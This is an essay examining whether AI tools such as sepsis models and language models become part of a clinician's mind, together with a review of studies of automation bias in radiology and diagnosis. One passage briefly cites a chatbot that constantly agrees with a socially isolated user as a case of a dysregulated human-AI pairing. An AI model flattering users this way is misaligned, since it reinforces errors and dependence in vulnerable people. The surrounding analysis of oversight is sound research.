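Suppose a doctor puts the chance of sepsis at 20% and a model's figure is 80%. If the model's figure is fixed and she moves halfway towards it each time she reconsiders, her estimate goes to 50%, then 65%, and gradually approaches 80%. The model's figure is an ordinary input, which we can explain without mentioning her.

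Now suppose the model also responds to her. At each exchange, she moves half of the way towards its last figure, and it moves a quarter of the way towards hers. After one exchange, she is at 50% and the model is at 65%. After two, they are at 57.5% and 61.25%, and they converge on 60%. In general, if she starts at *x* and moves by a fraction *h* of the gap, while the model starts at *y* and moves by a fraction *m*, they settle at

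(*mx* + *hy*) / (*h* + *m*)

The 60% figure fits the premise about properties of the whole, because neither party began with it and it depends on how readily each adjusts to the other. The premise about inputs and outputs also holds in one sense, because we can't explain the model's second answer without the doctor's first opinion. But we can still describe the doctor and the model separately. An experimenter could measure *h* by showing the doctor a fixed figure, and *m* by giving the model fixed opinions. The physiologists who sealed off the pressure sensors in rats' necks did much the same with the baroreflex, which is certainly a closed loop.

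Palermos could answer that the example is too simple, because each party always responds in the same proportion and his argument concerns non-linear relations. If the doctor trusted the model more when it was close to her own view, for instance, neither of them would account for a fixed share of the result. Their contributions would then be harder to separate, but an experimenter could still fix one party's output at many different values and record how the other responded. So the premises seem to show that the pair needs an explanation of its own, but not that it is a single thinker.

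Other philosophers reply to Adams and Aizawa that a cause can also be a part. The "mutual manipulability" criterion uses the two-way test for feedback to decide what counts as a part. *Extended spider cognition* applies it to spiders and their webs. The web is part of the spider's cognitive system if changing the web changes the spider's cognitive state and changing that state changes the web. Kirchhoff (2017), in *From mutual manipulation to cognitive extension*, treats mutual manipulability as an instance of continuous reciprocal causation and argues that such causes can be constituents in dynamic systems. *New mechanisms and the enactivist concept of constitution* likewise discusses a notion of constitution that unfolds over time and includes two-way causation.

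This reply has some force. A conversation consists of remarks that cause one another, and each remark is plainly part of the conversation, but not part of the person who hears it. So even if mutual causation can make things parts of a whole, we still don't know whether the whole is a person.

### How fast the loop has to be

Palermos accepts that his requirement excludes some proposed extensions of the mind, such as shopping lists and directory services, because the user and the artefact do not interact in both directions. It would also exclude a sepsis score that a doctor reads once.

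Otto's case is less clear. Markič thinks it depends on how we imagine him using the notebook, and she suspects the example still seems strange because of the timescale. The brain has its own feedback loops, and she expects that real cases of extended cognition would need much quicker loops than writing and looking things up, though she doesn't say how quick.

*Memory in the Loop* (2026) considers whether a memory store can be part of the working memory of an AI agent, a program built on a language model that carries out tasks in many steps. An agent can keep its memory inside its own process, which takes about 100 microseconds to consult, or across a network, which takes about 110 milliseconds, roughly a thousand times as long. The paper treats the fast store as eligible to be part of the agent's working memory and the slow one as an external tool. But in its experiments, agents wrote up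 to 17 items to the fast store and read from it only once per run, so a fast connection allows frequent interaction but doesn't ensure it.

Speed probably matters only in relation to the task. *Review of Cyborg Rights. Extending Cognition, Ethics, and the Law* (Capriati, 2026) reports that Palermos's more recent version of the requirement calls for ongoing feedback loops between person and artefact during the cognitive task. If a doctor discusses a diagnosis with a chatbot for ten minutes, and each exchange takes thirty seconds, the loop runs 20 times before she decides. If she cares for a patient with sepsis for 24 hours and the software calculates a new score every four hours, the loop through the patient runs about six times. If the developer retrains the model once a year, the loop through retraining does not run at all during a typical stay.

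These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that a conversation meets the requirement most easily and that retraining does not meet it at all. The loop through the patient meets it if the task is a whole day's care, but not if the task is deciding to prescribe the first antibiotic. Markič says we pick out a system by the process we are interested in, so perhaps no fact about the doctor and the software settles which description is right.

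Capriati also reports that, for Palermos, Otto's overall process of storing and retrieving information extends beyond his body even if the notes in his notebook are not beliefs. Similarly, the doctor's process of diagnosis could include the model even if nothing in the model's training data counted as her knowledge. In *Cyborg rights*, Palermos (2026) concludes that people probably already are cyborgs, or soon will be.

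### Part of the person, or a partner

Clark and Chalmers thought an extended mind implied an extended self. In their view, Otto's beliefs are part of who he is, and some of them are in the notebook, so Otto himself extends beyond his skin. The philosopher Brie Gertler, who rejects their account of the mind, agrees that the dispute is about where the self ends, so it is not merely verbal. Capriati doubts that the self extends so easily. Copying the data from our phones does not seem to intrude on us the way reading our thoughts would, and he concludes that we are not the information others have collected about us.

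Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, distinguish whether a tool is part of a person's mind from whether it is part of the agent, the one who acts. The second question depends on matters such as whether the person controls what she does or something is manipulating her.

They take up a distinction from Hernández-Orallo and Vold's 2019 work on "AI extenders", AI tools that do substantial cognitive work as part of a person's own thinking. If the tool E is not autonomous, it and the person A form an extended agent, written A[E]. This differs from a collective agent, written A+E, in which two or more agents act together.

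In Telakivi and colleagues' example, a taxi driver always has a navigation app on and doesn't question its directions while all seems well. She has become very good at getting around the city, but could hardly find her way without the app. The app has no destination of its own, so the driver is the only agent. A delivery robot is autonomous, so a person who works alongside one might be collaborating with it, but the robot is not an extender of her mind.

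The distinction depends on autonomy because collaboration needs at least two agents. When two people carry a table, each has a goal and either could stop. The driver has nobody to collaborate with, so her app can only be part of how she drives or an outside aid. If the pair is A[E], the tool could be the integrated component that the feedback criterion requires. If it is A+E, the doctor has a colleague, and we don't normally describe a colleague as a component of someone.

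This seems to conflict with Palermos's demand for mutual interaction, because a model that responds more to what a doctor tells it meets that demand better but also resembles a colleague more. However, a component can adjust its behaviour without being autonomous in the relevant sense. A pacemaker and an insulin pump both act without waiting for anyone's decision, but only towards a narrow target that someone else has set. For the distinction to work, autonomy has to mean more than this, such as choosing between goals or working out how to reach a broad one. This is an inference, since Telakivi and colleagues do not define autonomy in this much detail.

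Clark and Chalmers thought that a person's beliefs might be embodied in her secretary, accountant or collaborator, given enough trust and reliance, so they did not require the outside part to lack autonomy. This may conflict less with Hernández-Orallo and Vold than it appears to. A secretary who remembers an address for her employer plays the role of Otto's notebook, however autonomous she is in other ways. But if she decides whom to invite to a meeting, the decision is her own.

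*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* prefers the idea of AI extenders to the 1998 account because an extender does not require the person to accept its output automatically. A doctor who checks every alert could still be an extended agent. The paper considers the label less important than how coupling affects what the person can do unaided and what the pair achieves together. The trials of diagnosis and colonoscopy addressed these questions.

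### When the tool plans and acts

Suppose a bank analyst has an AI agent that investigates suspicious payments overnight. The agent decides which records to search, writes to customers for documents, and freezes small accounts without asking. In the morning, she reads its report and reverses two of its decisions, and the next night the agent handles similar cases differently. The feedback runs both ways, but the agent chose and carried out its own steps while she was asleep. She and the agent are more like a manager and a subordinate, or A+E.

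That afternoon she uses the same program one step at a time. The program suggests a search, she changes it and reads the result, and the program suggests another. The program now does nothing without her, so A[E] is a reasonable description. The classification therefore seems to depend less on the product than on how she uses it and what the bank permits it to do. Palermos's requirement leads to the same classifications in this example, because the afternoon's loop runs many times before each decision, while the overnight loop runs once a day, after the agent has acted.

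It isn't always clear what E is, either. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an ability a language model lacks on its own may appear once developers put it in a harness, the software that turns it into an agent, or place it among other agents. In one of its examples, language models that had failed to coordinate in the card game Hanabi played reasonably well when given explicit steps for reasoning and verification. Autonomy could arise in the same way. A model on its own produces text only when prompted, but the program that runs it all night can pursue an investigation. To classify the analyst's case, we should therefore look at the whole program she works with, not only the model inside it.

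*Generative midtended cognition* (2024) argues that generative AI poses new challenges for the idea of extended cognition, and therefore proposes a separate category for it. A new category may describe these cases better, but its definition would still need to specify whether the AI is part of the person.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Clark argues in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) that it is our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems that fluidly incorporate non-biological resources, and that recognising this changes how we should think about the threats and promises of AI. But even if people naturally absorb some tools into their thinking, they only consult many others. Applying his view to the doctor requires a way to tell whether she has absorbed the sepsis software or only consults it. The conditions he and Chalmers set out in 1998 suggest that she only consults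 it.

Zhao (2026), in *Gradual Cognitive Externalization*, proposes an experimental test as part of an argument that AI systems can gradually become part of their users' minds. Let *A*ₜ be the state of the AI at time *t*, and *H*ₜ₊₁ what the user thinks or does at the next step. The AI is causally coupled to the user if

*P*(*H*ₜ₊₁ | do(*A*ₜ := *a*′)) ≠ *P*(*H*ₜ₊₁)

Here "do" means that an experimenter sets the AI's state to *a*′ instead of only observing it. The user is coupled to the AI if this changes the probabilities of what she does next.

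The formula detects influence in only one direction. A sepsis alert passes if it changes what the doctor orders, but so does a fire alarm if it makes her leave the building. Zhao adds that the influence must be personalised, so that it affects this user differently from others, which would exclude the fire alarm. A personalised influence can still run in one direction, however. The two-way test also requires an effect in the other direction:

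*P*(*A*ₜ₊₁ | do(*H*ₜ := *h*′)) ≠ *P*(*A*ₜ₊₁)

Zhao covers this direction with a separate criterion, bidirectional adaptation. The AI must learn how this particular user makes decisions, the user must come to rely on this particular AI, and the two adaptations must depend on each other over a sustained period. Zhao proposes a minimum of six months. The accompanying formula is weaker, since it requires only that the mutual information between user and AI exceed some threshold. Mutual information measures how much we learn about one thing by observing another, and it can be high when neither affects the other. For example, a doctor's judgements and a model's scores would have high mutual information if both simply followed the patient's temperature.

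Another criterion is functional equivalence. In blind tests, nobody should be able to tell the AI's outputs from a person's. The AI must also handle new cases about as consistently as the user does, and its internal representations must correspond to the structure of the thinking it takes over. Zhao uses this criterion to exclude a thermostat, which exchanges feedback with a house but can't generalise beyond its narrow task. A program that writes emails in its user's style might meet the criterion, but it is an odd requirement for decision support, because a sepsis model is most useful when it detects something the doctor would have missed.

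Markič describes a different approach, which John Sutton calls the second wave of thinking about extended cognition. On this approach, the outside parts need not resemble the inner ones, and may contribute because they work differently. This fits the sepsis model much better. Zhao's criteria also exclude the notebook, the example that began the debate. Zhao places notebooks at the lowest of five levels of integration, as mere storage, and counts them as tools.

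The criteria depend on an assumption that experiments may be unable to establish. Zhao is a functionalist, someone who holds that a process counts as cognitive because of the role it plays, whatever it is made of. Zhao also assumes that behaviour reveals everything relevant to that role, and challenges critics to name an observable difference between a system that meets all three criteria and a genuine extension of the mind. A follower of Rupert could accept that no such difference exists and still say that the thinking happens in the person, because the embedded view predicts the same behaviour. Zhao accepts that people who reject functionalism will reject the framework.

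Even for those who accept functionalism, the evidence is incomplete. Zhao cites studies of how people adapt to a coding assistant and to ChatGPT, but says neither measured all the conditions for bidirectional adaptation together. Zhao writes that companies which turn an employee's messages and decisions into an AI agent already satisfy all three criteria, yet places current versions at the two lowest levels, which count as tool use. Whatever its level, an agent that answers colleagues and approves requests on a worker's behalf would look more like A+E.

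A convincing study would follow the same users for at least six months and intervene on both the users and the AI. It would compare removing the AI with swapping in an equivalent one, to see whether users depend on that particular AI. It would also check whether each user and AI together handle new problems at least as well as the user did alone at the start, which is how Zhao distinguishes an extended ability from a lost skill.

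Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) go further in *AI as Part of Self*, arguing that we should model AI as part of the user's self. They regard the self as a model the brain constructs, with boundaries that can expand to include whatever a person is coupled with. Users may take AI-generated preferences and ways of reasoning into their picture of themselves. They conclude that safety must come from designing how the person and the AI regulate each other, because controlling the AI from outside would miss failures of the combined system.

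Gutoreva and colleagues consider the objection that AI only produces statistical output and has no intentions. They reply that their claim is about the effects of the interaction, so they don't need to settle what the AI is really like. They also consider the objection that genuine coordination requires shared goals and similar speeds of adaptation, and answer that people often coordinate well despite contributing unequally.

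Neither answer deals with Adams and Aizawa's objection. Parents and teachers shape a person's self without being part of it, and AI might do the same. Gutoreva and colleagues cite Glickman and Sharot's experiments as support. The experiments are good evidence that AI can change how people judge, but not that it is part of those people.

Gutoreva and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly validated their framework, and that continuous two-way integration may occur only with sustained use or in certain tasks. They offer AI agents as a reason to adopt the framework, arguing that agents undermine ordinary supervision because they work through many steps before a person can recover control. But they concede that claims developed for conversational models may not carry over to agents, which weakens this argument.

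To make their case, Gutoreva and colleagues would need to show that treating AI as part of the self predicts or prevents failures that we would miss by treating it as a separate thing a person depends on. A hospital can already study a doctor and her software together, and design each with the other in mind, without deciding that the software is part of her. They suggest measuring the coupling by the mutual information between a person's decisions and the AI's, or by how far the person's conclusions depart from the AI's suggestions. But a doctor who copied every alert could score the same on both measures as one who examined each patient and happened to agree.

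## Automatic reliance and deliberate review

Hospitals want doctors to check a model's output before acting on it, which means examining it consciously and being able to reject it. But two influential accounts of how a device becomes part of a person favour devices that nobody checks. Clynes and Kline required the cyborg's regulation to run unconsciously, and Clark and Chalmers counted Otto's notebook as part of his mind partly because he accepts what it contains automatically. Nobody can scrutinise advice and accept it automatically at the same time, so the more carefully a doctor checks the output, the less the doctor and model seem to fit either account.

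The feedback criterion avoids this conflict because it sets no condition about consciousness. A doctor who examines every alert can meet it as easily as one who obeys every alert. Checking may even help her meet it, if an enhanced ability has to involve her own judgement. The conflict is a problem only for the stronger claim that the model is part of the doctor's mind or body.

Deliberate review is also a less serious problem for the 1960 definition than it looks. The doctor fails that definition whether or not she checks the software's output, because the software regulates nothing in her body. And Clynes and Kline accepted that conscious effort can influence automatic functions, as when people hold their breath. However, a doctor who checks carefully does seem to fit the extended mind conditions less well.

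### Trust that can be interrupted

Much depends on whether "automatically" has to mean "unconditionally", and human memory suggests that it doesn't. A doctor who remembers the usual dose of a drug normally acts on the memory without examining it, but if the dose seems ten times too high, she looks it up. Her memory is still part of her mind while she doubts it. The parity principle compares outside resources with inner ones, so it would be odd to require people to trust a model more than their own memories. Similarly, a pilot flies by the altimeter until it disagrees with another instrument or the view from the window, and then works out which is wrong. Both comparisons are inferences, but they suggest that people can rely on a resource automatically and still question it when it seems wrong.

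Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025), who review complacency about automation in healthcare, accept part of this. They note that practised procedures become automatic and need no continual deliberation, but add that decisions requiring critical deliberation "should not be automated, mentally or technologically". However, a doctor can't always tell in advance which decisions these are, because a wrong alert may look just like a routine one.

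Errors in memory and instruments may also be easier to notice than a model's errors. An unreliable memory often feels uncertain, and a pilot can compare several instruments that can fail independently. A language model can give right and wrong diagnoses in equally confident prose, and then only the doctor's own knowledge would make her stop and check.

The software's output sometimes affects how closely the user looks. The Radiological Society of North America describes an experiment in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. The radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI support. According to DOTmed, low AI scores seemed to reassure them, while higher scores prompted extra scrutiny. This is a sensible way to divide effort if the scores are right, but if a cancer gets a low score, the radiologist looks less carefully at a mammogram that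 needs close attention.

### How doctors respond to wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested whether radiologists notice when AI software is wrong. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a grade supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were not. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct grade about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were correct 20% of the time, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 46%.

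Sánchez cautions that the experiment used no real AI system, that 12 errors in 40 is far more than doctors would meet in practice, and that no patient depended on the answers. Every reading came with a suggestion, so the experiment does not show how many of the 12 the radiologists would have graded correctly alone. It is good evidence that wrong advice can mislead even experts, but it gives little indication of how often this happens in a clinic.

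In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

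That average covers all six cases. If the loss occurred only in the three with faulty advice, it was about 28 points per case, and probably more among the doctors who read the advice.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a language model system that looks up medical sources and cites them, and could change their own answers. The researchers left CORA's natural errors in place. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

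The average combines the physicians' responses to good and bad advice, which differed. In 171 decisions the physician was wrong and CORA was right, and the physician switched in 110 of them (64%). In 48 decisions the physician was right and CORA was wrong, and the physician gave up the right answer in 17 (35%). The physicians used some judgment about when to follow CORA, but they weren't very good at recognizing when it was wrong.

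Two studies of pathologists' work look more reassuring. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, saw an AI estimate, and could then revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. Twenty-nine of these changes corrected an error and 38 introduced one, so automation bias occurred in about 7% of assessments. Time pressure did not change how often this happened but seemed to make the errors larger. In 5,264 observations, a crossover trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found only 12 cases (0.2%) of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer.

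Both rates are low partly because they include all the cases in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. The lung model was wrong in only 120 observations, so the 12 harmful adoptions occurred in one in ten of its errors. If we divided Chanda's 17 abandoned right answers by all 736 decisions, as for the other two rates, the result would fall from 35% to 2.3%. The pathologists seem to have resisted wrong advice better than the dermatologists, but by much less than comparing 0.2% with 35% would suggest.

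Janhonen and colleagues say that experts are no better protected than amateurs, since complacency is partly learned. Other results suggest that experience gives some protection. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI marks, some of which pointed to aneurysms that were not there. On scans with false marks, inexperienced readers gave the lowest suspicion rating in 19 of 30 readings without AI and only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers gave it in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. But in the 2023 experiment, even the most senior radiologists graded more than half of the misleading cases wrongly.

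This may not be specific to machines. A doctor who defers to confident advice from a model might also defer to it from a colleague. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human expert, and it lowered their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

### Influence before deliberation

Riva (2025), in *Toward a New Science of AI as Cognitive Infrastructure*, argues that AI increasingly influences what people notice, and therefore what they can scrutinise. Psychologists often distinguish System 1, fast and intuitive thinking, from System 2, slow and analytical thinking. Riva and his colleagues add "System 0", the search engines, recommender systems and language models that filter and rank information before either kind of thinking begins. On a hospital ward, software might sort 30 patients by risk. If it ranks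 an urgent patient 28th, the doctor may reach that patient too late, however carefully she examines each one.

Gutoreva and colleagues conclude that conventional oversight cannot reach this level. If so, the doctor could question every alert while the ranking still steered her attention without her noticing. Better checking would then leave this part of her reliance on the system as automatic as before. A defender of extended minds might welcome that, but it would worry a hospital.

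*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing this. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme read 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with commercial software, while cameras tracked their eyes. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the software missed. The readers' median sensitivity for these cancers was 71% without the software and 39% with it. They also looked at the images slightly less actively when using the software, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47.

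That change in gaze is small compared with the 32-point fall in sensitivity. The readers may have looked at many of the cancers and judged them harmless because the software had not marked them. Eye tracking cannot show whether they knew the missing marks were influencing them, and some may have deliberately relied on the software. A 2023 study that Janhonen and colleagues describe suggests that clinicians may not notice such influence. Misleading AI advice contributed to nearly half of the errors they made while using the AI, but those interviewed denied that it had misled them.

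The readers did not simply follow the software's marks, either. When the software had marked something harmless, they correctly cleared 39% of cases with AI and 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one such case, in which the marks had suspicion scores of only 10% and 35%. Six of the ten readers wrongly flagged the case without the software, and two did with it. The low scores may have reassured them even though the marks drew their attention.

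Riva proposes looking for effects that users don't notice through "infrastructure breakdown" experiments, which take AI away after people have become used to it. These would reveal dependence, but not necessarily influence that users are unaware of. Gutoreva and colleagues' claim that oversight cannot reach System 0 seems too strong. A hospital could have radiologists read a sample of mammograms before the software marks them, or send a nurse to assess some of the patients it ranks lowest. Either step would let the hospital oversee the selection process, which it can't do by checking individual alerts alone.

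### Regulated and dysregulated hybrids

Checking a model's answer can be part of the feedback loop between a doctor and the model, whereas the original conflict depends on the assumption that checking weakens their connection. When a doctor tells a chatbot that its diagnosis doesn't explain the patient's rash, she is checking its answer and also giving it something to respond to. Her objection changes the next answer, which may change her next question. If she had accepted the diagnosis without replying, the exchange would have ended there.

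*Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) offers a classification that allows for this. It sorts pairings of humans and AI by, among other things, how much the two exchange and how much control the human keeps. Conventional decision support tools are "instrumental hybrids", with strong human control and little exchange. Language models used as collaborators are usually classed as "co-operative". In "integrated hybrids", the exchange is so close that perception, control and decision-making are spread across the human and the AI.

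An integrated hybrid is "regulated" if the human can still monitor, interpret and constrain what the coupled system does. Solé and colleagues expect close coupling to help with this, because corrections can travel quickly. In a "dysregulated" hybrid, the coupling is just as close but human control has weakened, so the feedback amplifies errors, dependence or delusions. One of their examples is a socially isolated person who becomes attached to a chatbot that constantly agrees with him. They stress that this can happen to intelligent people too.

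If this classification is sound, careful review does not make a pair any less integrated. It makes the difference between a regulated and a dysregulated pair. But a reviewer also has to correct errors faster than the exchange produces them. Suppose each exchange would multiply an error by *g*, and the doctor's checking removes a fraction *q* of the result. The error then changes by a factor of *g*(1 − *q*) each time, and it shrinks only if

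*q* > 1 − 1/*g*

If *g* is 1.2, she has to remove a little over a sixth of the error in each exchange. If *g* is 2, roughly the value estimated from the experiment with sad and happy faces, she has to remove more than half. The formula is an inference from the simple feedback model used earlier, and *g* probably isn't constant in real conversations.

Solé and colleagues give no measure of how much control is enough, and they place each system by judgement. Their classification also gives little support for calling the sepsis alert part of the doctor, because an alert with no reply would be an instrumental hybrid at best.

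*AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems* (2026) goes further and proposes building the checking into the loop, as a cycle of detecting a problem from the user's behaviour, diagnosing it and acting on it. For example, a program might detect that a doctor had accepted 20 recommendations within seconds of seeing them. It would then have to determine whether the cases were easy or she had stopped reading. If she had stopped reading, it would ask for her own assessment before showing the next recommendation. The framework offers propositions for experiments to test, so it is not yet known whether such a cycle works. Janhonen and colleagues warn that extra verification tasks can start to feel like unnecessary rubber-stamping, which would make the problem worse.

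### Explanations, training and prior judgement

Explanations are supposed to show doctors why a model reached its answer so that they can notice bad reasoning. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, systematically biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. Accuracy was 63.9% with explanations added, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

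A newer experiment is more favourable. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2), and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw its standard output. Some of the gain may have come from better advice, because the step-by-step output gave the right diagnosis in 80% of cases, compared with 75% for the standard output. The advantage over the standard output was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for the radiologists' backgrounds.

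Citations seem to have made the physicians in Chanda's study more willing to follow both right and wrong advice. When they thought at least one source supported CORA's answer, they adopted right advice in 77% of the cases where they had been wrong, compared with 34% when they thought none did. But they kept their own right answer against wrong advice in only 8 of 23 cases when they thought a source supported that advice, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought none did. Nobody randomised the citations, and a wrong answer with an apparently supportive source may be more plausible in other ways. Still, the physicians had consciously scrutinised the sources and rated each one, and in most of these 23 cases they gave up a right answer.

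How easily a doctor can verify the advice may matter more than whether it comes with reasons. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to corroborate. A colonoscopist can quickly inspect a spot the AI has marked. A doctor checking a diagnosis from a long case history has to redo much of the reasoning, and a fluent explanation may convince her that she doesn't need to.

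The evidence on training is limited. The Pakistani trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make doctors immune, but it does not show whether they would have done worse without it, because all of them had taken the course. Vicente and Matute's students made fewer errors with the AI if they had read how often it was wrong, so a specific warning may help more than general education. However, their task was sorting coloured cells, which is much simpler than diagnosis. In RSNA's press release on the mammography experiment, Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making sure they feel accountable for their decisions, but the experiment did not test any of these.

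Another proposal is to show the doctor the AI's answer only after she has given her own. In Everett and colleagues' trial, clinicians who saw the AI second did no better in the end than those who saw it first. But that trial measured general performance and didn't test whether clinicians would catch planted errors. The dermatologists and the experts who estimated tumour cells also gave their own answers first, and some people in both studies still abandoned correct answers. To find out whether answering first reduced the harm from wrong advice, researchers would have to compare these participants with people who saw the same advice before answering.

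Asking people for their own answer before they see the model's makes it possible to measure how much they rely on the model. Without knowing what a doctor thought beforehand, we can't tell whether she reached the same conclusion as the model independently or copied it.

### Two teams that accept 90% of advice

Hospitals often know how much of a model's advice their staff accept, but this figure is not enough to judge how well they review it. Let *c* be the share of advice that is right, *a*ᵣ the share of right advice that a team accepts, and *a*ᵥ the share of wrong advice that it accepts. The overall acceptance rate is

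*A* = *c a*ᵣ + (1 − *c*) *a*ᵥ

Quite different values of *a*ᵣ and *a*ᵥ can give the same *A*. Suppose a day team and a night team each receive 1,000 recommendations, 900 right and 100 wrong.

| | Day team | Night team |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 880 of 900 | 810 of 900 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 20 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| All advice accepted | 900 of 1,000 | 900 of 1,000 |
| Wrong advice caught | 80 | 10 |
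| Right advice rejected | 20 | 90 |

Both teams override 10% of the advice. The day team catches 80% of the errors, while the night team catches 10%. The night team overrides right and wrong advice at the same rate, so it would do equally well by rejecting every tenth recommendation without reading it.

If catching an error always leads to the right decision, and rejecting right advice always leads to a wrong one, the day team decides correctly in 960 cases and the night team in 820. Accepting all of the model's advice would have given 900 correct decisions, so the night team's 100 overrides leave its patients worse off than if it had never overridden the model.

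Otto, who accepts whatever his notebook contains, would have both rates close to 100%. The day team accepts nearly all the good advice but usually not the bad, which is much closer to how people treat their own memories. The day and night teams have the same high overall acceptance rate, so that rate alone does not show whether a team exercises oversight.

Sánchez suggests that override rates should be evaluated as a safety indicator, but override rates alone would not distinguish these teams. A high rate isn't necessarily a good sign either. In the Kenyan trial, experts considered most of the officers' departures from the advice unjustified. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that researchers who measure trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task often fail to capture when the AI is useful to clinicians. A team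 could be excellent at telling right advice from wrong and still gain little if the advice concerned questions it had already settled.

Chanda and colleagues use a finer pair of measures, from a framework by Schemmer and colleagues, which leaves out cases where the doctor and the model already agreed:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the doctor switches to the AI's answer, among those where she was wrong and the AI was right.
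- Relative self-reliance is the share in which she keeps her own answer, among those where she was right and the AI was wrong.

A perfect reviewer would score 100% on both measures. A doctor who always deferred to the AI would score 100% and 0%, and one who always ignored it would score 0% and 100%. The dermatologists scored 64.3% and 64.6%.

To calculate these figures, a hospital has to know which answers were right, which may take months of follow-up. It also needs enough errors to count. If a model were wrong as rarely as the lung pathology model, in about 2.3% of cases, staff would have to review about 4,400 cases to meet 100 errors. Testing doctors on old cases with planted errors would be quicker, but doctors who knew they were being tested might take more care than they do on a night shift. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, points out that keeping a human in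 the loop relies on people being effective and consistent reviewers, which they aren't always. A single good score therefore wouldn't show that staff review reliably.

Acceptance rates also don't measure changes in confidence. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing AI output. When they changed their confidence but not their grade, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. Such a resident may be less likely to ask for a second opinion, although her recorded grade has not changed.

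Review time can help if the hospital looks at more than the average. Two teams might both average 40 seconds per recommendation, but the night team might spend 40 seconds on every one while the day team spends 30 on right advice and 130 on wrong advice. Time can also depend on the display. In the eye-tracking study, according to AuntMinnie, readers took a median of 25 seconds when the software marked nothing and 34 seconds when it made four or more marks. A long review may mean only that the screen was crowded or the case was hard. A very short one is easier to interpret, since a doctor who accepts a page of advice in two seconds has not read it.

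## Which deployed arrangements meet the criterion

Only some of the ways people work with AI models involve feedback between the two. Five common arrangements are a radiologist reading a mammogram with an AI score, a doctor in a running exchange with a language model, an official reviewing claims that an algorithm has flagged, a military analyst searching images with software, and a programmer supervising AI agents on long tasks. Trials and usage data describe the radiologist, the doctor and the programmer in some detail. The official and the analyst are typical cases rather than particular offices or products, so the verdict on a real system could differ. No published work seems to apply the feedback criterion to any of the five, so all the verdicts are inferences.

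Each arrangement has a living organism and an artificial component. "Integrated" has its widest sense in the table, because none of the five would meet the criterion if the person had to wear the component. A feedback loop can run through a person's senses and decisions, but the component must also respond to the feedback it receives. Each arrangement is assessed over a single case, such as one mammogram, patient, claim, image search or task.

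| Arrangement | Feedback within one case | Ability enhanced? | One system? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist with an AI score | No, because her reading does not change the score | Unclear | No | Fails |
| Doctor in an exchange with a language model | Yes, because each answer depends on her last message | Yes, on written cases | Arguably, as A[E] | Passes while the exchange lasts |
| Official reviewing flagged claims | No, because her decision does not change the flag | Not shown | No | Fails |
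| Military analyst with image software | Only if she can direct the camera | Not shown | Arguably, if she can | Could pass if she directs the camera |
| Programmer supervising agents | Yes step by step, little on a long task | Partly | A[E] step by step, A+E on a long task | Passes step by step, fails on a long task |

### Mammograms and conversations

In the Swedish screening trial, software scored each mammogram before anyone read it. The score and the software's marks can influence a radiologist a good deal, as the experiments with wrong suggestions showed. But if she decides that a marked spot is harmless, her decision changes neither that score nor how the software scores the next mammogram. The influence runs only from the software to the radiologist, so the arrangement fails the two-way test however much she relies on the software.

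A small change to the product could reverse this verdict. If she could outline a suspicious area and the software then recalculated the score using her outline, she and the software would each affect the other. So the verdict depends on what this software can do, and would not hold for every radiologist who uses AI.

The doctor's exchange with a language model meets the criterion, but the evidence that each influences the other comes from separate experiments. Lopez and colleagues showed that a clinician's opinion changes a model's answers, and Everett and colleagues showed that a model's analysis changes clinicians' answers. Neither study measured how the two influences build up over a long conversation.

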